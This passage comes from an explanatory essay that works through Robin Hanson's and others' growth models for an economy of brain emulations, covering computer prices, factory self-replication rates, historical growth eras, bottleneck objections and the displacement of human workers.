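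Hanson expects emulation cities to be near the sea and closer to the poles, where cooling is easier. According to Reason, he speculated that the first might be in Norway. In 2025, OpenAI announced a data center near Narvik, in northern Norway, that would run on hydropower. But companies also build data centers in Texas and Louisiana, which are hot, so a cold climate is evidently not essential. Electricity is only about 5% of the cost in the $0.60 example, and a company with expensive chips loses more by waiting for power than by paying for extra cooling.

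The first emulations would probably run in the same kinds of places, because they would be too slow to need a 15 km city. By the time they were fast enough to need one, their owners would have computers and power plants on several continents. Owners could easily replace the computers in a new location, since they would soon want newer models anyway, but a city drawing 100 gigawatts would also need a new power supply.

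## Calculating growth when labor can be manufactured

An economy that rebuilt its computers and power plants every few years would have to invest a large share of its output. Its growth would depend on how much each round of investment added to output. Today, the number of people limits how much investment can add. For example, a bakery that keeps buying ovens for the same three bakers gets less extra bread from each new oven.

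Whole countries have the same problem. They can build a factory in a year or two, but raising a worker takes about twenty years, however much they save. In the growth models Erdil and Besiroglu favor, people also produce new ideas, so long-run output growth can only be a small multiple of population growth. They put this limit at around 3% a year, which they consider consistent with the historical record.

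If factories can make workers, the bakery's owners can buy another oven and a computer that runs another baker. Extra output can then pay for more of nearly everything that produces output.

### Hanson's simplest model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson started from a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᶜ

Y and A are output and technology, as before. M is ordinary computers, such as one running a spreadsheet, and K is all other capital, including education. Labor is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them, such as emulations. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as if some other factor were fixed.

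Investors move money between kinds of capital until all of them earn the same return. If the interest rate is constant, other capital has to grow at the same rate as output, g, because its return is b × Y/K. Each computer earns c × Y/M, and the amount it must earn falls along with its price, at a rate d. The number of computers therefore grows at g + d.

While intelligent machines are still too expensive to build, labor grows only with the human population, at a rate n. If technology improves at a rate t, output grows at:

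g = t + a×n + b×g + c×(g + d)

Solving for g gives:

g = (t + a×n + c×d) / (1 − b − c)

Once it pays to build intelligent machines, investors treat them like any other computer, so labor also grows at g + d. The equation becomes:

g = (t + (a + c)×d) / (1 − a − b − c)

Human population growth has dropped out, and falling computer prices now make labor cheaper as well as computers.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

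Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grows 1.5% a year and technology improves 1% a year. Computer prices halve every two years, so d is 0.693 divided by 2, or 34.7%.

1. Before intelligent machines, technology contributes 1%, population growth 0.25 × 1.5% = 0.375%, and cheaper computers 0.02 × 34.7% = 0.69%. The total is 2.07%.
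2. Dividing by 1 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 gives growth of 4.3% a year, a doubling time of 16 years.
3. With intelligent machines, technology still contributes 1%, but cheaper computers contribute 0.27 × 34.7% = 9.36%. The total is 10.36%.
4. Dividing by 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.23 gives 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months.

Most of the tenfold increase comes from step 3, where the total is five times as large as in step 1. Reinvested output can now buy labor, which shrinks the divisor and doubles growth. The 45% is a continuously compounded rate, so output is 57% larger after a year.

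The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, at about 80% a year (45% + 34.7%), and doubles roughly every ten months. Output per worker halves every two years, along with the price of computers.

Jobs that only humans can do slow growth less than one might expect. Suppose such jobs keep a share of 0.05, leaving 0.22 for machines of all kinds. Technology then contributes 1%, population 0.075% and cheaper computers 7.62%. Dividing the total by 0.28 gives growth of 31% a year, so output doubles every 27 months. But this result depends on the Cobb–Douglas function, in which other inputs can make up for scarce human labor fairly easily. In the earlier example where output was the harmonic mean of thinking and physical work, a fixed supply of physical work kept output from ever doubling.

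Hanson also worked out a version in which machines take over many types of jobs one after another, and growth jumps by a similar amount. All the versions assume that factories can make any number of machines instantly and that nothing wears out, which raises the growth rate. They also assume that technology keeps improving at its old pace even in an economy growing ten times as fast, which lowers the growth rate.

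### When technology improves with production

To relax that last assumption, Hanson tried a model of learning by doing, in which technology improves as producers gain experience. The level of technology rises by about 17% each time the economy's cumulative output doubles, and the price of computers falls by about 46% each time accumulated experience with them doubles. Hanson picked these values because they reproduce the original economy, with its 16-year doubling time.

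If machines take over enough work to lower the human share from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. With fixed rates of improvement, the same change would shorten it only to 14 years. At a human share of 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible, and the growth rate keeps rising.

Growth makes computers cheaper, which adds to growth. As long as each round of this feedback is weaker than the last, growth settles at a constant rate. The equation's divisor starts at about 0.09, falls below 0.01 when the human share is 0.241, and is negative at 0.24. So growth accelerates permanently once machines take over only 4% of the work humans are paid for.

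That threshold is suspiciously low, and it depends on the assumption that computers get 46% cheaper with each doubling of experience. If they got only 20% cheaper and everything else stayed the same, steady growth would last until machines had taken about 65% of labor's share. But the model would then no longer reproduce 4.3% growth at the start.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion without assuming a steep learning curve. In their model, an economy spends part of its output on research, and ideas get harder to find as research proceeds. Growth accelerates if the exponents of all the inputs that investment can increase, plus a measure of the returns to research, add up to more than 1. They set this measure at 0.32, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the exponents must add up to more than 0.68. In Hanson's model, they add up to 0.52 before intelligent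 machines and 0.77 after, or 0.72 if some jobs stay human. Acceleration is therefore a fairly robust result, provided machines can also do the research.

### How much depends on computer prices

Falling computer prices account for nine-tenths of the 45% growth rate. If they stopped falling, introducing intelligent machines would raise growth in Hanson's basic model from 2.9% to only 4.3% a year. Manufacturing workers would not by itself produce rapid growth, because doubling every input that factories can make raises output by only 71%, so reinvestment soon brings diminishing returns.

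The growth estimate is also sensitive to the strength of those diminishing returns. Hanson raised all three exponents by 20% and lowered technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same. The divisor after the transition fell from 0.23 to 0.076, and the doubling time fell to under six months.

Computer prices were falling quickly when Hanson wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded producer prices falling 20% to 27% a year from 1996 to 1999, slightly slower than the 29% a year at which prices halve every two years. Since then, computer prices have almost stopped falling in the official figures. The computer price index in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic purchases* was 100 in 2017 and still 95.3 in 2025.

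Yet AI chips have improved even faster than Hanson assumed. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, which is equivalent to the price of a given level of performance falling 33% a year. The table shows the results of putting each of these trends into Hanson's equations and leaving his other values unchanged.

| Computer prices | Growth before intelligent machines | Growth after | Doubling time after |
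|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Official index, 2017–2025 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Producer prices, 1996–1999 | 3.9% | 34% | 24 months |
| Halving every two years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |

The chip trend is more relevant to emulations than an index of all computers, and official indexes may miss some improvements in quality. But the chip record covers only three years, and price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, when a new generation of chips arrived. Epoch AI also measures peak processing speed, while most of an emulation's hardware cost at today's prices is memory.

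Memory became more expensive in 2026. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported that soaring memory costs would raise the prices of many AI servers by more than 15% from early 2027. The official quarterly series, *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers*, shows that prices for all kinds of computers rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

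The median advertised rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 also rose, from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Under Hanson's assumption, it should have roughly halved. By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

None of this is strong evidence against the long-run forecast, because the price in Hanson's model is the cost of making a computer. A shortage can raise what buyers pay even as that cost keeps falling. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, as Fortune notes, so its prices could rise or fall a lot without any change in manufacturing costs.

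Other kinds of AI are getting cheaper much faster than chips are. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If machine labor in general got cheaper at that rate, output in Hanson's model would double every three to four months. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the fall, so the rest must come mostly from better software and lower margins. Emulations would miss most of the software gains if, as Hanson assumes, nobody knows how to redesign a brain.

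### How fast digital workers could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu hold computer prices constant and still find that growth could be explosive, which they define as at least 30% a year. They get this result because the exponents in their production function add up to 1, so doubling workers and capital doubles output. Each round of investment then raises output by as large a percentage as the one before.

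In their model, labor has an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, and growth is fastest when 70% of that investment goes into digital workers. They set the level of technology to match the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. If a digital worker does as much as an average American worker, the result is:

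growth rate ≈ 1,262 × s × (cost of one digital worker in dollars)^−0.7

At their figure of $15,000 for a brain that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, produces growth of 30% a year.

If a brain needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, each worker costs $150,000 and growth drops to 6%. To return to 30%, the economy would have to invest all its output, leaving nothing to consume. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore considered explosive growth unlikely at the prices they used if a brain needs that much computation. They treated 10¹⁶ as a high estimate, but Carlsmith's plausible range extends to 10¹⁷, and an emulation may well need more.

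One objection is that more workers making the same products may not make anyone richer. Doubling the number of bakers in a bakery doesn't help people who already have enough bread. The objection has less force for emulations, because they are customers as well as workers. Output can double because twice as many emulations are buying computing time and electricity, much as a country's output can double when its population does. This kind of growth would not raise anyone's standard of living.

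### The same calculation at current prices

The $15,000 was too low for 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it reaches that rate only when half the numbers in one of its inputs are zeros. Epoch AI's data imply a rate of about 2,000 trillion. They also divided three years of costs by three years of computing, which gives the cost of a worker for one year. Their growth formula needs the cost of creating a worker. At the 40% utilization they assumed, a $30,000 H100 supplies 0.8 PFLOP/s, so the 1 PFLOP/s needed for one worker costs $37,500, and growth would have been 16%.

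Since then, cheaper chips have brought the cost down to about the original estimate. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar's worth of chips could perform 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second, or 175 billion 8-bit operations a second. At 40% utilization, the chips needed to emulate a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $14,300.

A worker also needs the rest of the server, a building, power and cooling. The installed server in the earlier $0.60 example costs $14,200 per PFLOP/s of peak performance, or $35,400 at 40% utilization. Memory would be the largest cost for an emulation. Holding one brain's synapses takes about 700 of those servers, or nearly $300 million of equipment. Memory bandwidth would probably limit the emulation to 125 times human speed, and at that speed the equipment would cost $2.4 million per human-speed worker.

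| What the cost covers | Cost per worker | Growth at 20% savings |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $14,300 | 31% |
| Chips, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $143,000 | 6% |
| Installed servers, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $35,400 | 17% |
| Installed servers, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $354,000 | 3% |
| Servers with enough memory for every synapse | $2.4 million | 0.9% |

An emulation that works 12 hours every day puts in 4,380 hours a year, about 2.4 times as many as a typical American employee. Counting that extra work lowers the $35,400 to about $14,600 per human-equivalent worker and brings growth back to 31%.

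Robot bodies would lower growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot but leave it out of the calculation. If a fifth of emulations do physical work, as Hanson expects, robots add an average of $20,000 per worker. Adding this to the $14,600 cuts growth to about 17%.

Wear and delays matter more than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. If computers and other capital wore out at 30% a year, growth would fall by 30 percentage points, and the economy would have to save 40% of its output instead of 20% to keep growing at 30%. Savings rates that high have occurred in East Asia but are rare elsewhere. If investment also took an average of a little over three years to produce results, a 30% growth rate would drop to about 19%. That is below Erdil and Besiroglu's own threshold, although they think such delays can safely be ignored next to the other uncertainties.

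The calculation also assumes that buying huge numbers of chips wouldn't raise their price. In October 2026, companies were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A year's rent at that rate is $24,000, nearly the chip's 2025 purchase price of $26,000, though the rent also covers power and the rest of the data center. Ordinary AI already creates enough demand to keep rents this high, and profitable emulations would add to that demand until chip factories caught up.

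The memory estimate changes the result most. At $2.4 million per worker, an economy that invested in emulations would grow more slowly than today's economy. The cost would have to fall by a factor of about 160 for growth to reach 30%. That fall would take 13 years if memory improved as fast as AI chips did from 2023 to 2025.

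## Checking the growth rate against history and factory production

Hanson's basic growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, much longer than the few weeks that *The Age of Em* forecasts. Hanson bases the shorter figure on economic history. He measures how much growth sped up from one era to the next and estimates how fast the economy would grow after another jump of similar size. A separate check is to calculate how quickly factories could build more factories if machines did all the work.

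### Three eras and two jumps

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, starts with hunter-gatherers, whose numbers grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about 4 million when farming began. That is between eight and nine doublings, or roughly one every quarter of a million years. Growth was much faster in later eras.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
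|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If growth sped up again by a factor of 60 to 250, a 15-year doubling time would shrink to between three weeks and three months. But the article says the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

Starting from a six-year doubling time would explain the mismatch but introduce another inconsistency. *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Finney, 2004) reposts an essay in which Hanson argues that the industrial era is still speeding up and will eventually double output every six years. Dividing six years by 60 and by 250 gives 37 days and nine days, which is roughly the article's range. But if industry's true doubling time is six years, the jump from farming was 150-fold, not 60-fold, and the next doubling time would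 be nine to 15 days.

Growth has since slowed. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. If that rate jumped 60 to 250 times, output would double every five weeks to five months.

### How the six-year figure turned out

The six-year figure comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The May 2000 revision compares two kinds of curve. One adds four exponential terms and has an average error of 1.8%. The other joins three eras, with some transitions abrupt and others gradual, and has an average error of 1.7%. Hanson preferred the second, in which the doubling time of world output in the industrial era approaches 6.3 years.

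The forecast of weeks depends heavily on preferring the three-era curve to the four-term curve, which fits almost as well. If the next jump resembles one of the earlier ones, the three-era curve gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term curve gives anything from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson also tested both curves on data that stopped in 1900. The four-term curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-era curve predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the shift to industry about 40 years too late.

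The three-era curve has since failed a second test. In the 2000 revision, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part in 2020. The growth rate at that point is the average of the farming and industrial rates, 5.7% a year, and is still rising. The curve implies that output would grow 3.8-fold between 2000 and 2025, but it little more than doubled.

Hanson's 1998 forecasts of the next jump are harder to score because their dates differ so much. In June, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) said the economy might move to a doubling time of one month to four years within "the next 50 years or so". That same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) used a model of investment to put a shift to fast growth about a century and a half away. In September, *Singularity* (Hanson 1998) quoted the programmer Hal Finney's summary of the historical argument, which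 Finney took to suggest a two-year doubling time within a few decades.

If "a few decades" means around 2025, the change has not come, because the economy is not growing at the 41% a year that a two-year doubling time requires. The 50-year version runs until 2048 and the 150-year version until 2148, so either could still prove right. Hanson gave the historical argument "substantial credence" but said it left a lot of uncertainty without a theory of what would cause the next jump.

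### Few eras and poor data

There have been only two jumps between economic eras. Even if the next one comes from the same distribution, the chance that its size falls between theirs is one in three. Hanson sometimes adds an earlier jump of about 150-fold, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. With three jumps, the chance that a fourth falls within their range is one in two. But the size of the largest animal brain doesn't measure an economy, so it is doubtful whether that jump belongs in the series.

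The early figures are also very uncertain. The economist Bradford DeLong estimated world output before modern times mainly from population, reasoning that output per person hardly changed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls his estimates plausible but does not analyze them in depth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal review, found most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. It traced one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures for the farming era draw on population estimates from the same line of research.

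The review mainly criticized a rival theory, in which growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the economy. It concluded that a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. That conclusion is compatible with Hanson's eras, but one commenter objected that a model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers and fits the period since 1500 badly. *Hyperbolic growth* also describes the record as gradual acceleration, with a slowdown over the last forty years. It still forecasts faster growth eventually, but with the economy's doubling time falling in steps from 20 years to ten to five, rather than suddenly to weeks.

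Hanson conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that data on the animal, forager and early farming eras was "pretty poor". His proposed test was whether the shift from foraging to farming built up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, as the model predicts, without a sudden revolution in behavior 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists had recently found stone spear points 200,000 years older than expected, which he took as support. This is weak evidence about growth rates, since early spears show what people could make but not how fast their numbers grew. The test also assumes that the changes to farming and to industry were about equally smooth, but the change to farming is much more abrupt in the three-era curve.

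History shows that growth rates can change enormously. But we can't infer much from it about whether the next doubling time would be three weeks or three years, or anything about whether emulations would cause the change.

### How fast factories could build factories

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the 2026 study that supplied the server prices in earlier examples, takes a more direct approach. Its author, who posts as djbinder, is a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The study combines US government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

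Suppose a workshop has $1 million of equipment. After paying for steel and power and replacing worn parts, it can make $600,000 worth of similar equipment a year. If it immediately uses all the new equipment to make more, its stock of equipment doubles in about 14 months. A whole economy also needs the right mix of industries, because machine factories and steel mills each need the other's output to expand. The study finds the mix that lets all industries grow together at the fastest possible rate when the economy reinvests everything. Economists call this rate the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

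If labor were free and factories kept their present hours, output would grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. If every plant ran around the clock, the doubling time would fall to ten months with realistic stops for maintenance, or six months with no stops.

Including the cost of machine labor lengthens the doubling time at present factory hours only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2 years. The study assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it repays its cost in about six weeks. If a brain needs 1 PFLOP/s, an installed server costing $425,000 can replace more than 100 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. If robots cost ten times as much and labor needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years.

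In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to about 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Robot manufacturing and data centers together would make up less than 2%.

These results apply to emulations only if emulations are about as cheap to run as the study's AI workers. At 1 PFLOP/s, the computing for one worker costs about $3,300. The earlier estimate, which included enough memory for every synapse, requires about $550,000 of equipment for the same amount of work, or 170 times as much. At $30 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that equipment would take nine years to repay its cost. Even the study's pessimistic case has far lower costs than this, so its growth rates describe either an economy of emulations after memory gets far cheaper or an economy in which ordinary AI does most of the work.

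### Mining, delays and consumption

The study then adds other things that slow growth. The table shows the doubling time in months as each one joins those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Present factory hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Doubled equipment needs for mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
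| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits. By the study's estimate, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two or three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

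Oil and gas matter much more. If extracting them took ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall to 0.41. Companies have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its author agrees that four hours of storage isn't enough, so 0.45 is probably too high for present technology.

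The table accounts for clean energy only by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel, which gives a rate of 0.70. That is much faster than the study's result for solar power. If delays and consumption slowed a solar economy in the same proportion as they do in the table, it would double in a little over three years with plants working around the clock. That is far faster than today's growth, but far slower than doubling in one year.

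Delays matter more the faster the economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy expands nearly fivefold while equipment sits idle on a building site for two years. The study assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install things throughout construction.

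Consumption has the largest effect in the table. The study uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs spending now against having more to spend later, and reinvests a little over half of output. Competition could push that share up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. Emulations on a subsistence wage would consume most of what they earn, but the study already counts the robots, computers and power that machine workers need as costs of production, so the consumption it adds would mainly be that of people who own land or capital.

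The growth rates also apply to an economy that has already moved into heavy industry. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories, and according to the study's forecast, the change will take several years. Energy production might take about four years to double the first time and about two years to double again.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that robots able to make more robots would at first double in number in about a year. The world's most recent doubling of its robots took six years. They also expect AI to raise physical output before then by directing human workers. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a total of about ten times. They call the work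 a rough research note. Their initial doubling time is similar to the input-output study's, but both estimates assume machines that can do every job.

### Getting from a year to a month

An economy that doubles every month grows at a rate of 8.3 a year. That is about nine to 14 times the study's range of growth rates for factories that run around the clock and reinvest everything, after mining costs and delays. If all equipment started work as soon as it was made, the average piece would have to repay its cost in about 44 days. With a one-month delay, it would have to repay its cost within 22 days of starting work, because the economy would have doubled while it waited. With a three-month delay, it would have five and a half days to do so.

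Automation would therefore have to come with equipment that costs much less per unit of output. Some savings need no new technology. Automated companies could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. They could also build machines to last a few years instead of thirty, since an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in thirty years and leave an old machine practically worthless.

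An emulation economy could even go back to older production methods. American factories have spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, which made sense while wages were rising but increased the equipment needed per unit of output. If labor were free, the economy would grow less than half as fast with today's methods as with those of 1947. Later parts of the input-output study combine such changes and estimate a doubling time of four to eight months.

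Energy also limits how fast the economy can double. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles in about seven days. In general, the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 times the payback time. Today's large silicon installations have a payback time of about a year, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months.

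Much lighter panels could relax this limit, because most of the material in today's panels helps them last 25 years outdoors. A system built to last one year, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, might generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Building the factories that make the panels also takes energy and time, which raises the shortest doubling time to about 16 days. So energy doesn't rule out monthly doubling, though the design relies on a kind of layered solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Chips and robots have longer supply chains than panels, and their limits are harder to calculate.

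Smaller machinery could also speed up growth. Suppose engineers shrink a lathe to a fifth of its length, width and height, and its cutting tool moves at the same speed. The lathe weighs 1/125 as much and makes parts that weigh 1/125 as much, but it finishes each in a fifth of the time. It therefore produces five times as much per kilogram of machinery. An engineer who commented on the study used this reasoning, and assumed round-the-clock operation and shorter-lived equipment, to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop.

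Not everything speeds up in this way. The engineer listed ovens, electric motors and processes that depend on heat spreading as exceptions. If customers wanted full-sized goods, the small machines would also eventually have to build full-sized machines. Emulations might suit such workshops because they could run fast enough to control small, quick bodies. In his 2008 article, Hanson imagines bodies a few millimeters tall. But an emulation economy mostly needs more computers, and smaller machine tools would not speed up the chemistry of making chips.

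Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies in days. They take the flies as evidence that machines with some ability to sense and react could also double in days. But an economy has to build things like power stations, so the example shows only that something much simpler than an economy can reproduce that fast.

They also consider how quickly robot-building would improve with experience, and guess that the number of robots has to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the number of robots doubles in a year at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After 12 doublings, or about five and a half years, the number of robots doubles in less than a month.

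By then there would be 4,096 times as many robots. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the robots started by using as much energy as the world does now, they would reach monthly doubling close to that limit. If each improvement took five doublings, the robots would need a millionfold expansion first and would run out of energy long before that. Monthly doubling therefore needs automation and either fast learning or a large stock of better designs that engineers can work out before building much.

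### The dispute over bottlenecks

Caplan doubts that an emulation economy would achieve even a small part of this. On Econlib, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month. He says there are hundreds of bottlenecks, including natural resources, location and regulation, and that something as simple as zoning could be enough to prevent such growth. Hanson reports that Caplan would be amazed if emulations doubled the world's growth rate.

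Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Bottlenecks might delay the start of the new era, but the book is about what happens after people overcome them. He also thought governments would have a strong reason to remove obstacles if this could let one city or nation quickly dominate the world.

Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He considered a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous, even if emulations arrive, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 blog debate, commented on Caplan's shorter post and asked which part of the infrastructure couldn't be doubled in a year with any amount of technology.

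The input-output study partly answers that question. If machines can do all the work cheaply, it finds no shortage of materials or equipment that would keep growth near 3%. That is good evidence against Caplan's claim about natural resources, at least for the first few doublings. The study does not model laws, so it does not address zoning. A one-year wait for permits might not slow builders much if they can apply a year early, but a cap on the number of power stations would stop growth once it was reached.

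Hanson's point about competition matters here because rapid growth needs only one place to start. Suppose a region with 1% of world output doubles its output every year while everywhere else grows by 3%. World growth would double to 6% in less than two years, and the region would produce half of the world's output in about seven. But it would soon need more ore and fuel than most small regions have, and other governments could refuse to sell it any. So the region would have to be large or rich in resources, or have willing trading partners.

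Caplan's objection is much stronger against monthly doubling. If a permit took a year, the economy would have to grow 4,096-fold while builders waited, to keep doubling monthly. People had generations to adapt their laws and customs to farming and industry. Emulated officials could work faster, as another reader of the shorter post pointed out. At 1,000 times human speed, they could hold six months of continuous hearings in under five hours. But they couldn't speed up a test of how a new alloy ages, or a vote among biological humans who own the land.

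## Tracing the transition for human workers

An emulation would begin to threaten human jobs once an hour of its work cost less than an hour of a person's. In 2008 blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson described how emulations might reach that point. He doubted that anyone would fund a project with a 1% chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but thought dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. Most would fail within a decade. The first emulation that worked would probably still be too expensive to sell, so its makers would look for ways to simplify it while checking that it stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find.

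### The first jobs to go

Suppose a copy costs $200 per subjective hour at first, and the cost halves every two years. After two years, the copy costs $100 an hour and can undercut a lawyer who earns $120. After four years, it can undercut a programmer who earns $60, and after six, a bookkeeper who earns $30.

Emulations would take over physical work later, partly because much of it pays less and partly because it needs a body. In his 1994 essay, Hanson thought that emulations with crude fingers, eyes or ears could write novels or do mathematics, and that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. After eight years, the copy in the example costs $12.50 an hour. A $100,000 robot that lasts five years and works 4,380 hours a year adds about $4.60, for a total of about $17.10, which could just undercut a cleaner who earns $18. The price of the robot therefore delays the change by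 only about a year, but the delay could be much longer if nobody can build a robot that cleans as well as a person.

Hanson expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulated workers. Shulman replied that a company could avoid this delay by selling music, books and computer games online without revealing who made them. High speeds would be useful mainly once whole groups of emulations worked together, because an emulation that runs much faster than its human coworkers spends most of its time waiting for them. High hardware rents would also keep emulations out of lower-paid jobs while computers were scarce.

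Workers in the remaining jobs could lose income before any machine can replace them. Bookkeepers who can't find work may apply for cleaning jobs, which lowers cleaners' pay.

### How the last technology to arrive sets the pace

The example assumes that computers are the last of the three technologies to become good enough. Scanners and cell models already work by then, so people can watch the cost of running a copy fall for years. If good cell models arrive last instead, computers may already have been cheap for decades. The first working copy might then cost a cent an hour to run, and could undercut the lawyer and the bookkeeper on the same day.

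Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 scenarios with different guesses about when each technology would be ready. Computers were the last to be ready in 56%, neuroscience (including the cell models) in 35%, and scanning in 8%. With another set of data on past computer performance, the shares were 32%, 51% and 17%, so the ranking is not much use as a forecast.

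The model is more useful for showing how the order in which the technologies arrive would affect the transition. Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy when the first one arrived, taking that sum as roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a person. If computers came last, it would buy one at most, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. If another technology came last, the most common results were below 1,000, but a quarter were at least several billion and a tenth were at least 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how plausible the most extreme figures were. People would also get less warning if computers didn't come last. When computers are the obstacle, researchers can emulate small animals long before they can afford to emulate a human. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after years of apparent failure, when few people were still paying attention.

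Sandberg counted only processing and assumed that adequate memory would be available many years earlier. At 2026 prices, memory costs far more than processing, so the model probably overstates the chance of a sudden arrival. But scanning and cell models are also far from ready. A reasonable estimate today for running a fast copy with enough memory is $300 an hour. If prices fell 30% a year, that would drop below one cent in 30 years. If scanning and cell models took that long, the change could still be very sudden.

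A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives another reason to expect a jump. Engineers usually improve their own designs a little at a time, but an emulation copies a design that evolution has already finished. The comment compares this to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where getting better at picking the lock gains nothing until the door opens. Hanson similarly expected that most emulations that fell slightly short would go mad and be useless as employees.

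Sandberg (2010) argued in *Why early singularities are softer*, a talk with Shulman, that human-level AI would have a gradual effect if it came early, because researchers could barely afford to run it. If it came late, after computers had become much better than necessary, its makers could run many copies at once. Sandberg thought a late but gradual arrival was hard to argue for, and said that emulations could benefit from spare hardware too. Yet in the 2014 model, scenarios in which computing power is the last requirement to be met tend to happen later than the others. Emulation could arrive late because emulating a brain takes an enormous amount of computing, and its effects would then be gradual, so the date alone isn't enough to predict how sudden the change would be.

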